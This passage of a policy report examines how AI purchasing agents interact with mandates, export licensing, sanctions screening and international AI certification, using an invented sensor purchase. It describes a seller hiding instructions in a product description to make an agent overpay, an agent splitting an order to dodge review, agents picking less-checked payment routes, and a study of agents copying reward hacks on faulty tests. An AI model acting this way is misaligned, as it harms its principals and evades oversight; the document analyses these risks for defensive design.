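Under the model law's exception for unexpected actions, the shop can't rely on the purchase if the consumer could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the consumer didn't expect it. A shop that had received a mandate with a limit of 600 would find it hard to claim ignorance. Mandates could therefore weaken a seller's position as well as strengthen it.

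None of these rules fully settles disputes between the consumer and the company that provides the agent. Goodwin expects courts to decide them case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

### Authorised, but illegal or unwise

In the acceptance rule, a mandate is part of the evidence e_j. It helps a checker establish whose order it is, but not whether the order is lawful. If the retailer signed a valid mandate to buy from a manufacturer on the American sanctions list, the bank in New York would still have to freeze the payment. The mandate might even make the retailer's position worse by proving that it asked for the purchase.

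A mandate also can't show that the agent chose well. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The ticket meets every condition the user set, but the user will probably miss the second flight.

Deliberate manipulation is more serious. A seller could hide instructions in a product description that lead the agent to pay $590 for a $200 desk. With a $600 limit, every signature would be valid and the price would be within the mandate. ATI made almost no difference to such attacks because its checks cover the sender and contents of a request, but not why the agent made it. A lower limit would reduce the loss, but the user would have to approve more purchases personally, and South warns that people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex.

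## One purchase by an AI agent, checked in three jurisdictions

A mandate can prove whose order an agent has placed, but each jurisdiction still has to decide whether the order is lawful. This example uses an invented purchase and real laws. A Malaysian company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $200,000 on equipment for its factory in Penang. The agent orders 60 thermal sensors, small infrared cameras that detect overheating machines, from a German supplier for $3,000 each, or $180,000 in total. The company pays in dollars, so the money goes through a bank in New York. The three jurisdictions are the EU, the United States and Malaysia.

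### The checks on the original order

Infrared cameras have military and civilian uses, so many of them are on the EU's list of controlled dual-use goods. The list exempts certain cameras that take no more than nine images a second, but these sensors take 30, so they aren't exempt. A general EU authorisation covers exports of most listed goods to a few destinations, such as Japan and the United States, but not to Malaysia, so the supplier needs an export licence.

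The supplier therefore applied to BAFA, Germany's export control office, before the agent placed any order. A manager at the Malaysian company signed a statement that the sensors would stay in the Penang factory, and BAFA licensed the export of up to 100 of them. Without this advance licence, the order might have had to wait for weeks.

| Check | Evidence needed | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|
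| EU control list | Technical specifications | Mostly, if the specifications are accurate |
| EU export licence | Licence, quantity, buyer, intended use | It can match an order to a licence, but officials decide whether to grant one |
| EU sanctions | Names and owners of the buyer | Yes for names; a person reviews possible matches |
| US sanctions, at the New York bank | Names in the payment message, ownership data | Same as for EU sanctions |
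| Malaysian foreign exchange rules | Invoice and purpose of the payment | Mostly, for an ordinary import |
| Malaysian import rules | Customs declaration, invoice, any permit | Mostly, but officers may inspect the goods |

Most of these laws make a company responsible for the result without requiring a person to make every comparison. The main exception in practice is intended use, because software can record the manager's statement, but a person has to judge whether a factory of that size needs 60 thermal sensors. Germany also requires companies that apply for such licences to make a member of senior management responsible for export control.

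As in the furniture payment, the checks don't back each other up much. The New York bank wouldn't notice a missing German licence, and BAFA doesn't decide whether the payment complies with American sanctions.

The mandate should also specify which costs count toward the company's own limit. If the limit had to cover a 10% import tax, the order would come to $198,000, leaving only $2,000 for freight.

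Regulators can do more of this work in advance by approving the buyer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an American programme, Validated End User, that has done this since 2007. Approved buyers can receive certain dual-use goods without an individual licence for each order if they accept monitoring and commit to particular uses. This suits agents because regulators make the slowest decision before the purchase. But an approved buyer that breaks its commitments can receive several shipments before anyone finds out.

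### A reseller in a fourth country

The German supplier now quotes a delivery time of six weeks. The agent finds a reseller in Singapore with the same sensors in stock for $3,200 each. The total of $192,000 is still within the agent's limit.

Buying the sensors through a reseller in Singapore changes which jurisdictions are involved. Singapore is now one of them, because it has its own permit system for exporting such goods. The EU may no longer be involved, because the sensors left Germany earlier under a different licence, although the reseller may have promised BAFA not to resell them without permission. If the reseller instead asks the German supplier to ship directly to Penang, the EU is involved again, and the existing licence may not cover a sale through a reseller.

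A sound design ties each passed check to the details it depends on, such as the seller, goods, quantity, price, currency and destination. When the agent changes one of these, the software determines again which jurisdictions apply and cancels the affected passes. The Malaysian company's sanctions check can be reused if it is recent, but the check on the German supplier does not cover the reseller.

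Rechecking takes time and creates more chances for mistakes. At the 2% error rate assumed earlier, two independent rounds of three checks would wrongly stop 11.4% of lawful purchases, compared with 5.9% for one round.

The agent's freedom to choose is a bigger problem. If its instructions reward fast delivery, it will tend to pick sellers and payment routes with fewer checks, even if nobody intended that. In Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), practitioners expected agents to choose between banks, blockchains and payment systems in real time. As with Agorá's payment paths, that choice partly determines which states can check the purchase. The company could limit the agent to named suppliers, but would then lose some of the benefit of letting it search.

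Rechecking also depends on someone knowing about the change. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), American export controls on AI chips rely on someone being able to verify the end use after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide a way to do either. The same is largely true of sensors in a reseller's warehouse.

### Three orders of $60,000

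Suppose the supplier sends every order above $100,000 to an employee for review. The agent places three orders of 20 sensors each, perhaps because the supplier's stock arrives in batches. Each order costs $60,000, so none reaches the threshold, although together they make up the same $180,000 purchase.

A cumulative rule adds the orders up. With a_1, a_2 and so on as the values of one buyer's orders over 30 days, the rule is:

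Refer order k to a person if a_1 + a_2 + … + a_k > $100,000.

The first order passes. The second brings the total to $120,000 and goes to the employee, who may discover that the first 20 sensors have already shipped. A cumulative rule therefore limits the damage from splitting but doesn't prevent all of it. The rule also doesn't depend on why the agent split the order, which would be hard to establish.

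American export law has a rule of this kind. It exempts some shipments from licensing if their value is within a set limit, but exporters may not split a larger order to qualify. They also may not send one recipient goods in one category worth more than 12 times that limit in a year. If the limit is $5,000, the yearly maximum is $60,000.

The total has to cover the whole company, since an agent can copy itself or use a new key. It also has to include orders still in progress. Otherwise, if all three orders arrive in the same second, each check may find a previous total of zero. The software can avoid this by reserving each order's amount as soon as it arrives, as the EU's customs system does with quantities on a certificate.

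Adding up the orders is fairly easy when one supplier receives all three. If the agent buys from suppliers in three countries, the suppliers have to share their totals, or the company's bank has to keep a combined total. Suppliers may not want competitors to learn what their customers buy. Project Mandala's masked addition could let them check the total against the threshold without revealing individual amounts, but they would still have to agree on who counts as the same buyer. They would also face more false alarms, because a factory that needs $60,000 of parts every ten days would exceed the threshold every month.

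Existing fraud filters may catch some split orders by accident. The law firm Freshfields explains in *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) that many filters flag payment requests that arrive in quick succession, and that agents can have legitimate reasons for sending requests this way. Such a filter might stop three lawful orders placed within a minute and miss three suspicious ones placed a week apart.

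### A review that takes longer than the quote lasts

In another version of the purchase, the supplier's export manager asks why the factory needs so many sensors. The answer takes three days to arrive, but the quoted price was valid for only two. The new price is $3,400 per sensor, which brings the order to $204,000. Every state would now allow the purchase, but the agent no longer has authority to make it.

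The agent could order 58 sensors for $197,200 instead. That is a different order, so the software should recheck whatever depends on the price or quantity. It shouldn't ask the export manager about the factory again, because the manager has just answered that question.

Since a pending check doesn't count as a pass, the solution is to reduce how often a review and a quote overlap. The supplier can check the buyer, the product and the intended use before it offers a price, or agree to hold the price while a review is open. A supplier that holds its price bears the risk of a rise. If it charged 1% for this, the company would pay $1,800 to avoid a possible increase of $24,000.

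Agents also affect the length of the queue. If agents generate 30 referrals a day and the staff can review 20, after 20 working days 200 orders are waiting, which is ten days of work. Hiring more reviewers or charging agents a small fee for each quote they request would help. Telling reviewers to hurry would also shorten the queue, but mostly by making the reviews worse.

### A buyer that only one state has sanctioned

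Now suppose a shareholder who owns 60% of the Malaysian company is on the American sanctions list but not the EU's. American rules treat a company as blocked if listed parties own at least half of it, even if the company itself isn't listed. EU and Malaysian law permit the purchase, but the New York bank would have to freeze the $180,000 if it noticed the ownership.

Under the acceptance rule, the software should refuse the purchase before the company sends the money and, if possible, before it owes any. An agent that accepts a quote unconditionally may leave the company owing $180,000 that it can't deliver through New York. The order should therefore take effect only if every required check passes.

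The agent might propose paying in euros, which could be lawful, but it shouldn't switch currencies on its own after a sanctions refusal. The company's managers and the supplier have to consider whether the United States might threaten the supplier's bank. If another state forbade the supplier to follow the American sanctions, even the refusal could be illegal, and a person would have to handle the conflict.

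Although the buyer, the supplier and the goods are all outside the United States, the supplier loses a sale that its own government allows if it refuses.

### What lawyers and researchers said in 2026

The Fintech Foundation and Vanderbilt Law School hosted Clifford Chance's roundtable on 16 June, and the law firm's notes followed in July. The notes describe payments by agents as "natively jurisdiction-blind", but every regulatory framework discussed was national. Several participants doubted that cross-border solutions would emerge and expected separate systems along national lines.

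One hurdle they identified was the lack of a legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. But participants in a later session found that existing rules on payment initiation were enough for consumer payments within preset limits, if the agent's operator was regulated or worked through a regulated firm. Corporate payments were harder, because a company may need two signatures or the board's approval. The sensor purchase is a corporate payment.

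The notes summarise a discussion without naming the speakers, so they are better evidence of practitioners' concerns than of the law. They also give a reason not to exaggerate the scale of the problem so far. The agent payment protocol x402 had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions, but its volumes had since fallen considerably, and OpenAI had withdrawn its instant checkout pilot.

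Freshfields found a more specific gap in the British and European rules on strong customer authentication, none of which explicitly provides for a payer that isn't human. A bank could issue a short-lived token showing that the customer had already passed authentication, but firms may need regulators to confirm that this meets the rules. The rules wouldn't normally cover the sensor payment, which comes from a Malaysian account, but they could apply if a German company's agent bought from Malaysia.

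EU law on AI doesn't resolve this either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act doesn't define "agent", and that a provider's duties depend on the field the agent works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. An agent that processes invoices and triggers payments mainly raises data protection questions, while one that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The purchasing agent is therefore probably not high-risk under the Act, even though it buys goods with military uses.

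Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. They also want limits on an agent's privileges enforced outside the model, so the $200,000 limit should be in ordinary payment software and not just in the agent's instructions. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. By early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

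Australia's government commissioned a study of agents that deal with other organisations' agents, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The company has less control over what can go wrong in each successive setting. The original sensor order is mostly in the second setting, because the banks and the regular supplier have agreements. When the agent searches the internet for a reseller, it moves into the third, where the company may be unable to inspect or restrict the other party's agent.

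At a US House hearing on 2 September, lawmakers pressed Circle, which issues a digital dollar, on the identity controls needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026).

### Whether a refusal changes what agents do

A refusal stops one order, but the best recent evidence isn't encouraging about whether it also makes agents less likely to try the same thing again. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents from six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Many could look at a record of what their teammates had submitted.

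In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who saw a teammate's cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated themselves, although the record marked nearly all the cheats as rejected. In another experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. A note that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to only 68%.

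Vaid suggests that agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that the record also shows them a method that works. The second explanation could account for why agents copied even rejected cheats. In the sensor purchase, a shared log showing that the supplier refused one order for $180,000 but accepted three for $60,000 each would show other agents how to avoid the review.

Explanations worked better than labels. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in a chat message, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, it fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second. But when the cheat had already been accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

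Past exposure mattered less once a new agent took over. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent continued from written notes, 39% cheated.

These results come from programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents saw someone else's rejected work, so the results don't directly show how an agent reacts to being refused itself. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

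An agent may break the same rule again after a refusal, so its next order should go through every check again. The refusal should go to the company as well as the agent and explain the rule, though laws against tipping off may sometimes prevent a bank from giving that explanation. If the agent has found a workaround, the company should fix the rule and start a new session.

### Acts that never reach a gate

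A gate is a point, such as a bank or customs office, where somebody can stop an act before it takes effect. It works only on acts that have to pass through it, which is the main limit of per-jurisdiction verification.

The company's agent could avoid some checks without doing anything unusual. If it downloaded controlled design files instead of buying sensors, EU law could still require an export licence, but there would be no shipment for customs to inspect. If it paid with a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, from a wallet the company controlled itself, no bank in New York would screen the payment. According to the roundtable notes, much of the infrastructure for payments between machines is being built outside existing payment regulation. Participants worried that regulated banks would bear most of the compliance work because regulators can reach them.

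Physical goods can also leave the system after passing every check. Once the sensors are in Penang, somebody could truck them to another buyer. Malaysian law controls the export of such goods too, but officers would learn of the sensors only through an honest declaration or an inspection.

An invented example shows why coverage can matter more than accuracy. Out of 100 unlawful purchases, 60 must pass through a gate that stops 95% of them, or 57. Raising the gate's accuracy to 99% would stop about two more, while sending another 20 purchases through the original gate would stop 19 more. A very strict gate could even reduce the total stopped if enough buyers went around it to avoid the stricter checks.

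Companies can make a gate harder to avoid by controlling what the agent needs in order to act. The Malaysian company could keep its payment keys in software that won't sign a payment until every pass has arrived, and give the agent no other way to pay. This works only if the agent can't get other credentials. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, national leaders warned that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

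A state can also stop the agent itself. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a US letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. If the purchasing agent had depended on either model, the sensor order would have stopped even though it was lawful. An agent running a downloaded model on the buyer's own computers would have continued.

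### Certifying whole jurisdictions

States could assess how well other states regulate AI instead of checking each act. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization to do this. The organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual AI projects, and national regulators would continue to supervise the companies.

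The proposal has three main parts:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing advanced civilian AI, and the organisation assesses whether each jurisdiction meets them.
2. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions.
3. After a transition period, a state has to enforce these bans to keep its own certification.

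The third part is meant to solve a familiar problem with sanctions, which is that each state would prefer others to bear the cost. A state that stopped enforcing the bans would itself risk losing access to the market. Poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, which would make joining cheaper.

This would replace repeated assessments of AI oversight with one for each country. It wouldn't determine whether 60 sensors may leave Germany or whether a shareholder is on a sanctions list, because those questions concern a particular buyer and goods. The import ban would also need its own evidence, because a customs officer can't tell by looking at a sensor whether an AI system from an uncertified country helped design it.

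FATF, one of the models for the proposal, assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses, yet banks still check individual payments between countries in good standing. Certifying jurisdictions would therefore probably change how closely states check foreign AI, without ending the checks.

No such certification system exists more than three years later, but governments and companies have become more supportive of an international body. In June 2026, OpenAI called for one that could coordinate a slowdown in AI development (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization (Nemko Digital, *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body*, 2026). Its stated aims are cooperation and common standards. In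 September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). None of these plans, as reported, includes the trade bans that would enforce certification.

National rules may also be too different to certify easily. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the jurisdictions address the same four functions but differ in nearly everything else, including which models their rules cover. Only the EU and Korea define the covered models by a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold.

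The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting and sharing AI incidents. The countries themselves would have to do much of this work before an outside body could certify it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped write the 2023 proposal, co-led the assessment with two others.

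Certification of companies has advanced further. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that private auditors can certify a company's AI management under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and that Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for parts of their operations. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that international accreditation networks already support mutual recognition of certificates in other fields, but have to be extended to AI. Such a certificate would give the German supplier some evidence that the Malaysian company manages its agent responsibly, but it wouldn't show that the agent had permission to place this order or that the sensors would stay in Penang.
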